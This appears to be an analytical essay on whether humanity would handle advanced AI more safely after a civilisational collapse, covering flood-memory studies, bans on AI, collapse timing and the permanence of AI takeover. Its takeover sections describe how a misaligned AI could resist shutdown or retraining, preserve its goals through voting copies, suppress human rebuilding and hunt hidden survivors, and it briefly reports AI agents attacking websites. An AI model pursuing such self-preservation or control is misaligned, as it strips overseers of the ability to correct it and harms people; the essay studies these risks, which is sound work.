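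Sören Mindermann, one of Beckstead's readers, thought survivors of a war might learn a broader lesson. A war, unlike influenza, would be a failure of international cooperation, so they might get better at cooperating on other dangers. Beckstead doubted this because the many terrible wars caused by failures to cooperate don't seem to have made countries better at dealing with climate change. The twentieth century fits Beckstead's view fairly well. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, but the United States and the Soviet Union were in a nuclear arms race within four years of the second war's end.

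A war over AI might have a mixed effect on how careful survivors are. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, imagines that a country falling behind in the race to superintelligence becomes afraid and starts a war that turns nuclear. Some survivors might conclude that nobody should race to build AI again, and others that their side should have moved faster.

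The most direct warning would come from an attempted AI takeover that people defeated with terrible losses. Survivors would know that AI systems can turn against their makers, and roughly how it happened. But if the earlier civilisation had built aligned superintelligence and then collapsed in a pandemic, historians would find records of AI that had done what people wanted. They might reasonably decide that alignment was easy, even though their ancestors had solved it only after years of work or by luck.

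### How long do warnings last?

Some of the best evidence comes from the founding of Czech towns and villages. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied seven extreme floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845. They collected the founding dates of 1,293 settlements and measured each one's height above the nearest river or stream. For each flood, they compared settlements founded in the 25 years before it with those founded in the two 25-year periods after it. They used the Vltava basin as the test area and the rest of the Czech Republic as the control.

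In the first 25 years after a flood, people built higher above the water. In the next 25 years, they built new settlements at about the same height as before the flood, and the researchers found no further trend in the third and fourth generations. Among 252 places in valleys with mapped flood zones, about 10% to 15% of new settlements from the 17th to the 19th century were inside the flood zone, even after major floods. The researchers conclude that people act on a warning while eyewitnesses are alive, and forget a danger unless they are reminded of it about once a generation.

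The data can't show whether founders forgot the flood or remembered it and decided that having water every day was worth a disaster every century or two. Settlements in the control area also moved uphill after the floods, and by more than those in the Vltava basin, which is odd if the Vltava's floods were the cause. The researchers' explanation is that many of these floods struck much of central Europe. For AI, the difference between forgetting a danger and accepting it hardly matters, because people who accept the danger for its benefits are no safer than people who have forgotten it.

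If recovery took a century or more, everyone who had lived through the collapse would be dead before anyone could build advanced AI. Written warnings would last longer. According to Leipziger Zeitung's *When the floods swept across Europe* (2026), people still remember the Magdalene Flood of 1342, partly because of marks that recorded it. Fanta and colleagues doubt that chronicles change how ordinary people behave, but a clear instruction in the right place sometimes does. In the Japanese hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone from the 1930s carries an instruction not to build houses below it. Residents obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their homes. Elsewhere on the same coast, people had built below similar stones.

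Official promises can fade just as quickly. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the governor of Louisiana vowed that nothing like it would happen in his state again, according to a Czech University of Life Sciences Prague note on press coverage of the flood study. Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans forty years later.

MacAskill uses pandemics to make the same point. In the discussion of his draft, he wrote that he didn't think the 1918 influenza had made the world better prepared for Covid-19. A commenter called Simon disagreed, betting that earlier pandemics had improved the response, and gave the rapid development of vaccines as an example. Simon is probably right about the vaccines. But researchers developed them quickly largely because they had studied the related viruses behind two recent outbreaks, SARS and MERS, in laboratories that had kept working. A collapse would close the laboratories,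 so the survivors would have only their memory of the disaster to help them prepare for another.

Covid-19 seems to have been a weak warning. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill (2025) calls the warning effect of such disasters "real but also limited". He thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19, and is in some ways less prepared, because pandemics have become a partisan subject and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

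Preparations can also go out of date while people still remember why they made them. According to *Cost effective pandemic preparedness*, many systems developed after the 2009 influenza pandemic were irrelevant by the time of Covid-19, because video calls had become common and scientists could make new kinds of vaccine quickly. Safety rules that survivors wrote for the AI of the 2020s might be just as irrelevant to a system built on different principles two centuries later.

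### Would democracy and liberal values return?

How carefully a society handles AI may depend on whether people can criticise those in power. MacAskill thinks today's level of democracy is partly an accident of history, and that a rerun of history would probably produce less of it. In *How to make the future better*, he also expects the culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded. A bad outcome could become permanent if people with those values decided what advanced AI should aim for.

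OscarD thinks this is too confident. A nuclear war would devastate democracies in Europe and North America, but also Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East. The least affected places would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which grow plenty of food for their populations and are unusually democratic. OscarD got this list partly by asking AI language models, but a separate study OscarD cites also found Australia and New Zealand among the places best able to withstand a sudden loss of sunlight. This argument applies to nuclear war. A pandemic could spread anywhere, although remote islands would have a better chance of keeping it out.

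Democracy has also arisen more than once. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. About four seemed to have become democratic independently, namely ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America and Tlaxcala in Mexico. That is about 5% of the 74, and if 30 isolated societies each had a 5% chance, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one became democratic. OscarD calls this weak evidence, partly because it is hard to judge how democratic ancient societies were.

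One democracy among thirty would matter little if a dictatorship industrialised first and conquered it. OscarD replies that open political institutions seem to help economies grow over the long run, so the society that came to dominate might well be democratic. Existential Crunch's *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on collapse, gives some support for this. It reports that societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. But recovering well from an eruption does not show that a preindustrial farming society would industrialise first. David Manheim also argues that dictatorships may be better at pursuing a known goal, and a society copying old technology would have one.

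In a reply to OscarD, David Denkenberger worried less about whether good values would return than about when. Before they did, a recovering world could fall under a permanent global dictatorship, or build AI while its values were temporarily worse and so fix those values in the AI. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* (Aldred, 2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds that had lost 90% of their people and then regained their technology. Two readers' guesses leaned towards worse values. One expected values to be worse in 50 worlds, similar in 20 and better in 30, and the other gave 69, 30 and 1.

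Democracy would not guarantee caution about AI. The United States is a democracy, and its companies lead the current AI race. Free speech would help people expose a reckless developer, and elections would let them punish a government that protected one, but voters might also reward the government that delivered AI's benefits soonest.

### Is present society unusually careful?

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A student who comes top in an exam partly through luck will probably do a little worse in the next one. MacAskill applies this idea to societies. If ours is handling AI unusually well, and a society that recovered from collapse would be a random sample from the ways history could have gone, we should expect the recovered society to handle AI worse.

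A simple formula shows how strong the effect could be:

*p2* = *m* + *c*(*p1* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average risk across all the societies that might have developed AI, and *c* measures how closely the recovered society resembles ours, from 0 for a fresh draw to 1 for a copy. Suppose *p1* is 5% and *m* is 20%. A fresh draw would face a risk of 20%, the figure in MacAskill's illustration. If *c* were 0.5, because survivors kept many of our books, laws and values, the risk would be 12.5%. But if our society were unusually careless, with a *p1* of 35%, the same formula would give 27.5%, and the recovered society would be safer than ours.

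Part of the risk would not change. If aligning advanced AI is very hard, it will be hard for every society, however careful. Regression to the mean applies only to the part of the risk that depends on how people behave.

If our society let a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroy it, that would be evidence that we were not exceptionally careful, so our descendants might not be much less careful than we were. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse raise an opposing consideration. A world of many free countries may be more liable to large wars than a world under one authoritarian government, so a collapse would make it more likely that the lost society had been liberal. The society that replaced it would then probably be less liberal.

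In late 2025, MacAskill believed that society was on track to do unusually well, which he described as a low bar. Events in 2026 partly support this belief. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) compared the leading companies to racing drivers slowing down under a caution flag, though he noted that they had no formal agreement.

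Delaying development costs an AI company more than writing a letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done it. In September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most powerful models to work on safety, and later said that this had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

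The other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. The longer Chinese edition of the UA.News article reports that AI agents from the two companies had broken into American and Australian government websites and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap is also a reason to doubt that any one company could wait much longer.

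Amodei asked for a law because he thought voluntary steps were not enough. UA.News also reports that Donald Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down, and that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, disagreed with them. Rival companies that agreed to slow down together could also break competition law.

Nobody can say whether our civilisation is unusually careful with AI, because there is no second civilisation to compare it with. The nearest comparisons are with other technologies. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some kinds of gene-splicing experiment, and laboratories largely complied until there were guidelines. Physicists on the American bomb project mostly kept working after Germany's defeat, although fear of a German bomb had been their main reason for starting. AI developers in 2026 are less cautious than those biologists but more cautious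 than those physicists.

The developers' restraint also depended heavily on the choices of a few executives. This strengthens MacAskill's argument in one respect, because another society might have different people in charge. But if developers slowed down mainly because they had watched their own systems misbehave, a recovered society might see similar misbehaviour and react the same way.

### Could a ban on AI last for centuries?

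A frightened society might refuse to build advanced AI at all. The ban would then have to hold everywhere, since one successful violation could be enough to end it. If the chance of failure were the same every year, it would last as follows:

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Still in force after 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
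| 1% | 37% | 5% | less than 0.01% |

The chance that a recovered society would be careful with AI would probably change over time. The flood study suggests that fear would be strongest in the first generation, so a ban might be most secure at the start. But if parents and schools taught children that building AI was wrong, later generations might keep the rule without remembering the disaster behind it.

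A ban on advanced AI would be easier to enforce because inspectors could watch the few large factories that make advanced chips. But people would want fast chips for weather forecasts, medicine and games. If the ban allowed those chips, anyone who later broke it could build a dangerous system with little warning. A ban that also covered fast chips would be safer but much more expensive to obey, so more governments would want to abandon it.

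Single countries have kept restrictive policies for a long time. Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad from the 1630s and kept the policy for more than 200 years, until American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s. A world government would face no foreign power that could force such a change. MacAskill sees this as an argument for a more unified world, though he warns that a cruel or incompetent world power would be terrifying. Rebellion could also end a ban, and Simon replied that a world government might face more unrest, because leaders with no outside enemies have less reason to treat their people well.

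A ban could also end without anyone deciding to break it. In one of MacAskill's scenarios, people survive the arrival of advanced AI after several near-disasters, and a popular movement wins a complete ban. Birth rates keep falling, key industries close, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live with simple technology and can no longer make advanced chips. Their population eventually recovers, and their descendants have to face AI again, perhaps without knowing why it was banned.

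Most proposals today are for a delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify, postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but it argues that a delay would give them more time to solve the problems. A recovered society could gain the same benefit from a ban that lasted only fifty years, as long as researchers could still study small, weak models.

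## Why would a takeover by misaligned AI leave no chance of recovery?

After a takeover, misaligned AI systems would have reasons to stop people from regaining control. Unlike human rulers, they could copy themselves and would not grow old. A takeover could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. The survivors of a collapse would face hunger, disease and lost skills, but nobody would be trying to stop them from recovering. MacAskill expects humanity to recover from a collapse that killed 99.9% of people.

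Suppose the survivors of a collapse have a 10% chance of rebuilding industry in any given century. The chance that they have done it after 30 centuries is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, and it keeps rising. Now suppose that people under AI rule have a 10% chance of regaining control in the first century, while the AI still relies on some human workers, and that this chance halves every century as the AI builds more machines. Their chance of ever succeeding is

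1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …)

which is about 19%, however long they wait.

To take an invented figure, if people kept even a 0.1% chance of regaining control in each century after a takeover, they would on average succeed after about 100,000 years, which is short compared with the billions of years Parfit had in mind. For a takeover to be permanent, their chance would have to keep shrinking towards zero.

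### Why an AI would hold on to power

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds the aims of persuading others to do what the system wants and stopping them from changing its goals.

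People who had rebuilt their industry could switch an AI off, retrain it or build a rival. An AI in control of the world would therefore have a reason to stop people from rebuilding, whatever its goals.

Some philosophers think an AI would not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that writers often conflate: that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, and that agents will therefore pursue power. More money, for instance, would help most people with most of their plans, but few people organise their lives around getting as much as possible.

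In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used decision theory to examine that question and found some truth in the idea that they will. But he concluded that the idea may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

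These doubts mostly concern whether a takeover would happen. They give people living after one much less reason for hope, because an AI that had already seized the world would have shown that it pursued power, and would be the kind of agent for which Tarsney thinks the prediction works best.

An AI takeover might not be permanent if the AI's goals come to an end. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, contrasts a trading system that must give advice on one trade within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first system would gain little from taking over the world. Bales also imagines a group of AI systems with modest goals agreeing to seize control because that was the easiest way to achieve them all. Once they had achieved those goals, they might have no reason to stay in control. A permanent takeover therefore requires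 at least some AI with goals that reach far into the future, and Bales considers it an open question whether such systems will exist.

### What people would lose

Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, describes three ways that AI could disempower people:

| Form of disempowerment | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | AI systems force people to work in mines |
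| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life | AI systems take the farmland and electricity that people need |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over where civilisation goes | AI systems settle the galaxy without consulting anyone |

People do not necessarily lose power when AI gains it. When a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients become richer and more able to do things. AI systems would disempower people if they wanted human labour, feared human interference or took resources that people needed. Even then, trade might work better than force, because an AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, possibly with the help of other AI systems.

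Bales also points out that an AI would have most reason to control people while its abilities were in a middle range. A weak system couldn't control them, and a very strong one might not need their work or fear their resistance. Disempowerment might therefore be temporary, with the AI leaving people alone once it no longer had reason to control them. But a strong AI could still want their land, energy and raw materials. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that it might even have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

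In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might spare people because they care a little about human wellbeing, or because people have weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. People could live well and run their own affairs, but nearly everything that happened afterwards would be outside their control. If the AI systems also stopped them from leaving the solar system, waiting would not change this.

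People under AI rule could have better medicine and faster computers than anyone has today, so recovery would require regaining control over their future as well as today's technology. They would be unlikely to face AI risk again, because the AI would have a reason to forbid them from building a rival.

### What it would take to stay in control

An AI could not rule for long if its machines wore out and it could not replace them. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed watching for the point at which AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without people, and thought they could plausibly reach it within five to ten years. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she said such systems would need factories, mines, chip plants and robots to operate them. Her test is whether they could keep running and growing if a plague killed everyone.

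Doing without human workers would be hard for an AI, because chip-making relies on suppliers in many countries and robots would have to do the work of all of them. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI could use existing factories and laboratories to build better ones until it no longer needed people. The AI could also copy itself very quickly. The site estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025.

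An AI could copy itself to get engineers immediately, but it would still need physical labour. Until it had enough robots, it would have to pay, trick or force people to repair its power lines and load its machines. Those people could strike or sabotage the equipment, so this period would probably be humanity's best chance of regaining control. Its length would depend on how quickly robots could build more robots, but even a slow AI would have to get through it only once.

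*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions of years or longer, so a misaligned AI might never change its goals and give up power. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things, but a computer can store goals as data, compare several copies and repair any that differ from the majority.

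A majority vote among copies makes corruption much less likely to persist. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability falls to about 0.001%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the vote would not correct a design flaw that they all shared.

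An AI's behaviour might change even if its data stayed intact. Today's models have no separate file that lists their goals, and a system that keeps learning may come to understand an old goal in a new way. An AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would also have to solve the problem of aligning it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named the possibility of societies that stay stable for billions of years as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important in history.

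Even if the AI's goals drifted, people would regain control only if the new goals included giving it back or the change weakened the AI enough for people to defeat it. If one misaligned AI replaced another, people would still lack control. A takeover could therefore be permanent without perfect stability, as long as no later ruler gave control back or became weak enough for people to defeat.

War between AI systems is a more promising route to recovery. Exact copies might cooperate well if they all had the goal of bringing about the same state of the world. But copies could become rivals if each had the goal of keeping itself running, and so could systems from different companies. Bales notes that people might ally with some AI systems against others.

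However, an ally might not share its victory. The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico helped Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztecs in 1521 and then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries. An AI faction would also need less human help as it built more robots.

Some people might try to hide and outlast the AI. Remote islanders could survive a pandemic because a virus does not search for its victims, but an AI could search with satellites and drones. Even if it had only a 1% chance of finding a hidden group each year, it would almost certainly find the group within a thousand years. Hiding could keep some people alive, but they could not rebuild until the AI was gone, because mines, power stations and radio signals would give them away.

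An AI that had spread into space would be even harder to outlast. Self-sufficient settlements on many worlds would let its rule survive any single disaster, such as a supervolcano or a war on Earth, just as they would protect a human civilisation.

### Takeovers that fail or defeat themselves

An attempted takeover could cause a collapse even if it failed. MacAskill imagines a group of AI systems that tries to seize control and loses to people, perhaps with help from aligned AI. The fighting involves nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and destroys nearly all the electrical grid. Billions of people might die, and industry might take centuries to return. But no AI ruler would hold the survivors back, so they would be in much the same position as the survivors of any other war, unless the defeated systems' weights also survived and somebody later ran them again.

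An AI could also take over before it could run without people. Suppose it released a pathogen that killed most people before it had robots to replace them. Power stations would shut down without their staff, and the AI would get no new chips. If it had a million chips and lost 10% of them each year, it would have about 350,000 after ten years and about 5,000 after fifty, even if it kept the power on. The survivors would regain control of the Earth once the AI stopped working.

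A very capable AI would probably foresee this problem and wait. A less capable system would be more likely to strike early, as would one that expected its makers to retrain it soon and preferred a bad chance to none. An AI might also strike early if it did not care what happened after it reached some short-term goal.

Survivors might not know for decades which kind of takeover they had lived through. If factories kept working and the number of robots grew, the survivors' position would be getting worse. If machines failed and nobody replaced them, waiting would be the best strategy.

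### Losing control without a seizure of power

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

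The process would start when AI did most work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, leaving people with less money to influence what it produced. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

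Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. The group considers even the milder outcome an enormous loss of human potential. It also thinks that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either one.

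They expect the loss to be permanent for a reason closely related to the argument about takeovers. Past regimes did terrible things to people but still depended on them, so people kept some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs fell. A government with automated police, farms and factories could survive without its people's cooperation.

This argument for permanence is weaker than the one for a takeover, because no single agent would be working to stop people from reversing course. If the AI systems still followed instructions, a government could order them to hand decisions back. But a country that did so alone might fall behind its rivals, and the longer people waited, the more of the economy they would have to take back.

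One commenter in an online discussion of the idea expects people to fight back once the damage is obvious, as governments overhauled airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another points out that losing influence could feel like gaining it. Someone who types one sentence and gets a finished video has more power than before, even though the AI made nearly all the choices. If the loss felt like progress for long enough, people might not notice the damage until they could do little about it.

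### Could another intelligent species evolve?

Even human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth. In a comment on one of Arepo's models, Vasco Grilo estimated that after an event like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, there would be about a 0.05% chance that no intelligent species ever evolved.

Humans appeared roughly 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out. Grilo assumed this had an even chance of happening in that time, so he doubled the figure to get an average wait of 132 million years. He also assumed that evolution would have another billion years before the Earth became uninhabitable. If intelligence is equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance that it never appears in that billion years is e^(−1,000/132), or 0.05%.

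Arepo thinks the Earth will become unsuitable for intelligent life much sooner, in perhaps 100 to 500 million years, because the climate will change dramatically before the oceans evaporate. Putting those dates into Grilo's formula changes the answer a great deal:

| Time left for evolution | Chance of failure, average wait of 132 million years | Chance of failure, average wait twice as long |
|---|---|---|
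| 1 billion years | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 500 million years | 2.3% | 15% |
| 100 million years | 47% | 68% |

Arepo also doubts that intelligence like ours would return. Biologists disagree about why humans became so intelligent, and one theory is that people preferred clever mates. If so, our intelligence may have been an accident that would never happen again. Grilo replied that there is little evidence to decide between such theories, so he would rely mainly on how long evolution took last time.

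But the history of life on Earth is a biased sample. Only intelligent beings can ask how long intelligence took to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however rare it is elsewhere. If there were a 10% chance that intelligence almost never evolves, the chance of failure would be about 10% even with a billion years available. An estimate as low as 0.05% is justified only if we are nearly certain that the formula is right.

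The time needed for recovery also depends on the cause of extinction. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees and other apes, which might evolve human-like intelligence much faster than the small mammals that survived the dinosaurs did. Grilo's scenario removes much more of the human evolutionary line.

A new species would face other problems. Arepo expects that coal and oil would at best build up again to about their present levels, uranium would not return, and phosphorus would remain scattered across the seabed. The new species could therefore reach the point where it might destroy itself and never get past it. Arepo also thinks it would be less likely to share any unusually good values humans happen to have, but Grilo expects its values to be about as good as ours on average.

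A lasting AI takeover would also remove this second chance. An AI that wanted to keep its power would have the same reason to stop a new species as to stop people, and it would have millions of years to notice the species making tools. If the AI had covered the land with power plants and factories, there might be no wild animals left for such a species to evolve from. If it had left the Earth alone but settled the surrounding stars, the new species would be cut off from most of its possible future. A new species would have a real second chance only if the AI broke down or left everything within reach untouched.

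### Doubts about takeover and about its cost

Some experts do not expect a takeover. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterously ridiculous". His fellow winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the danger seriously. Bales, a cautious sceptic, guesses that AI will not seek power without limit, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He considers the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

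Others question whether a takeover would be as bad as extinction by other means. Arepo strongly supports the view that conscious AI could be as valuable as people, or more so, and users of Arepo's models can count a future run by such AI as a success. Grilo thinks human extinction caused by AI in the next few years would be bad, because there would be too little time to plan a good transition. In a future full of kind, conscious AI systems, however, Grilo thinks human extinction would not obviously be bad.

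This disagreement affects how much would be lost if people couldn't regain control, but not whether they could. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would be conscious or, if it was, whether it would create anything worth having. Someone who is comforted by the idea of another species replacing us in 100 million years would need a reason not to value conscious AI in the same way. One possible reason is that a species that evolved in groups would probably feel pain and affection much as we do, whereas a misaligned AI might fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing.

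## Does it matter whether the collapse comes before or after advanced AI?

The timing matters a great deal. A collapse before advanced AI postpones the risk of developing it, whereas a collapse after people have safely built aligned superintelligence makes a recovering civilisation face that risk again when it could have been avoided.

### A collapse before advanced AI

Without a collapse, the existential risk from AI is *p1*. A collapse with no recovery, which has probability *n*, is already an existential catastrophe, and a civilisation that does recover faces the risk *p2*. The total risk after a collapse is therefore

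*n* + (1 − *n*) × *p2*

The examples below are simple arithmetic with this formula, not published estimates. Suppose that *p1* is 10%, Ord's figure for AI, and *n* is 5%, the highest value that fits MacAskill's view of recovery. If the recovered society faced half our risk from AI, a *p2* of 5%, the total risk after the collapse would be 9.75%. This is barely below the 10% risk without a collapse, because the chance of never recovering would offset almost all of the added safety. If *p2* were 20%, the total would be 24%, more than double the risk without a collapse.

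The two risks are equal when

*p2* = (*p1* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

A collapse lowers existential risk only if the second run is safer than this break-even value:

| Risk in the first run (*p1*) | Break-even *p2* if *n* is 1% | If *n* is 5% | If *n* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 0% | none |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 47% | 44% |

"None" means that the chance of never recovering is larger than the risk from AI, so collapse would leave humanity worse off even if the second attempt at developing advanced AI were perfectly safe.

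If *p1* is 5%, a collapse almost certainly raises existential risk, but if it is 50%, a collapse could lower the risk even if the second run were only slightly safer than the first. However, people who put the risk that high usually think alignment is very hard, and it would be just as hard for a recovered society. They would therefore need a reason to expect that society to be more careful or better prepared, and the evidence for either is weak.

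The formula covers only AI and a permanent failure to recover. It leaves out the billions of people who would die, the nuclear and biological weapons that a recovered society might build on its way to AI, and the possibility of a lasting tyranny. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thinks that asking whether nuclear war could cause extinction misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons, because a war could add to that risk indirectly, by contributing to other dangers or helping a terrible regime become permanent.

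### Would a collapse buy time?

Some people have suspected that a collapse would make humanity safer. In an online discussion of how charities could best reduce existential risk, one participant reluctantly suggested that a nuclear war would probably lower the risk overall, because people would have more time to think about the risk while they rebuilt. They did not take this as a reason to start a war.

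Others in the discussion disagreed. One would say only that people were more likely than not to rebuild a technological society. On that view *n* could be tens of percent, far more than a safer second run could make up for. Another doubted that people can think productively about a technology before a serious research programme exists, and expected a war to damage clear thinking more than the extra time would help it. A third expected religious movements to take over and either deny that humanity could die out or welcome the prospect.

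The critic who worried about clear thinking also estimated that the possibility of nuclear war lowers the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Someone replied that, if the chance of a war were one in five and the chance of a good outcome without one were one in four, a war would have to remove 2% to 20% of the chance of a good outcome. The person who replied thought this plausible but gave substantial weight to the possibility that a war would help. They also suspected that people look harder for evidence that war raises existential risk because everybody already knows that war is terrible.

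McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a way to estimate the value of extra time. It uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between *state risks*, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, and *step risks*, which people face once, during a dangerous transition. An asteroid strike is a state risk because every additional century brings another chance of one. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, so waiting does not increase it and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

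McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. For state risks, McAleese used Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters, which total about 0.003% a year. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. A 1,000-year delay would add only about 3% in state risks.

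The gain of one point a year comes from research, and a society relearning how to make steel would do almost none, so this does not show that a collapse would help. A 300-year recovery would add about one percentage point of state risk and perhaps no useful work on alignment, and the collapse would also have destroyed much of what researchers already knew. On the same numbers, a ten-year slowdown agreed by governments would lower the risk by about ten points, since researchers would still have their computers and could continue their work.

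McAleese calls the one-point figure very uncertain, and nobody has measured anything like it. The two yearly rates are so far apart that a tenfold error would not change the comparison with state risks, though it could change the comparison with other step risks. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen dangers from technology combine to about 8% for this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese therefore thinks waiting hundreds of years would probably be unwise, since people might invent another dangerous technology in the meantime, with no aligned superintelligence to help them handle it.

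A recovered society would probably face some of these other dangers before AI, because making a dangerous pathogen takes far less industry than making advanced chips. McAleese also expects a great-power war to raise the risk from AI, because rival countries would find it harder to agree on limits and might compete more intensely to build the technology. A war that delayed AI would therefore also leave distrust between countries, which makes AI more dangerous.

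### A collapse after advanced AI

None of the possible benefits of a collapse apply once people have built aligned superintelligence, because they have no remaining AI risk to postpone. If *r* is the AI risk still ahead when the collapse happens, the collapse adds

*n* + (1 − *n*) × *p2* − *r*

to the total. With *n* at 5% and *p2* at 10%, the risk after any collapse is 14.5%, but the amount that the collapse adds depends on the date:

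| When civilisation collapses | AI risk still ahead (*r*) | Risk the collapse adds |
|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 10% | 4.5 points |
| Halfway through the transition | 5% | 9.5 points |
| After a safe transition | 0% | 14.5 points |

A commenter on MacAskill's draft made a similar point about value. If the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, the world today is worth only 90% of what it will be worth after people survive the transition. Preventing a collapse therefore becomes more important as people get further through it.

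MacAskill's draft describes several ways civilisation could still collapse after superintelligence, including an engineered pandemic. He thinks this could easily happen, because AI could let many more people design pathogens, while protecting everyone against them might take much longer. He expects even the worst such pandemic to leave survivors, because a pathogen would struggle to infect remote islanders, researchers in Antarctica, submarine crews and people with rare genetic resistance.

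Nuclear war is another route. MacAskill worries that an arms race driven by AI could greatly enlarge the world's arsenals before a war broke out. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* puts the chance of a serious, direct war between great powers before 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people and industry recovered within years, so these figures do not measure the chance of a collapse. They also cover the whole period to 2100, so they include wars both before and after advanced AI arrives.

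The race to control AI could itself start such a war. One commenter on the draft imagined a country about to build superintelligence loyal to itself and so take control of the future. Other nuclear powers would have a strong reason to attack first, even if they expected the system to treat their people well, because many leaders would rather keep their own power than live under a benign foreign one. MacAskill had argued that a world with one trusted leading power would be less likely to collapse after AI, since fewer governments could start a global war. The commenter's scenario suggests that trying to create such a world could be the most dangerous part.

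A failed AI takeover could also wreck civilisation. MacAskill's most speculative route to collapse is a ban on advanced AI and centuries of falling birth rates. Simon, who commented on the draft, doubts this route because groups with high birth rates would eventually reverse the decline. A decline over centuries would also give people time to print what they knew, though a society that had banned AI might not want to preserve instructions for building it.

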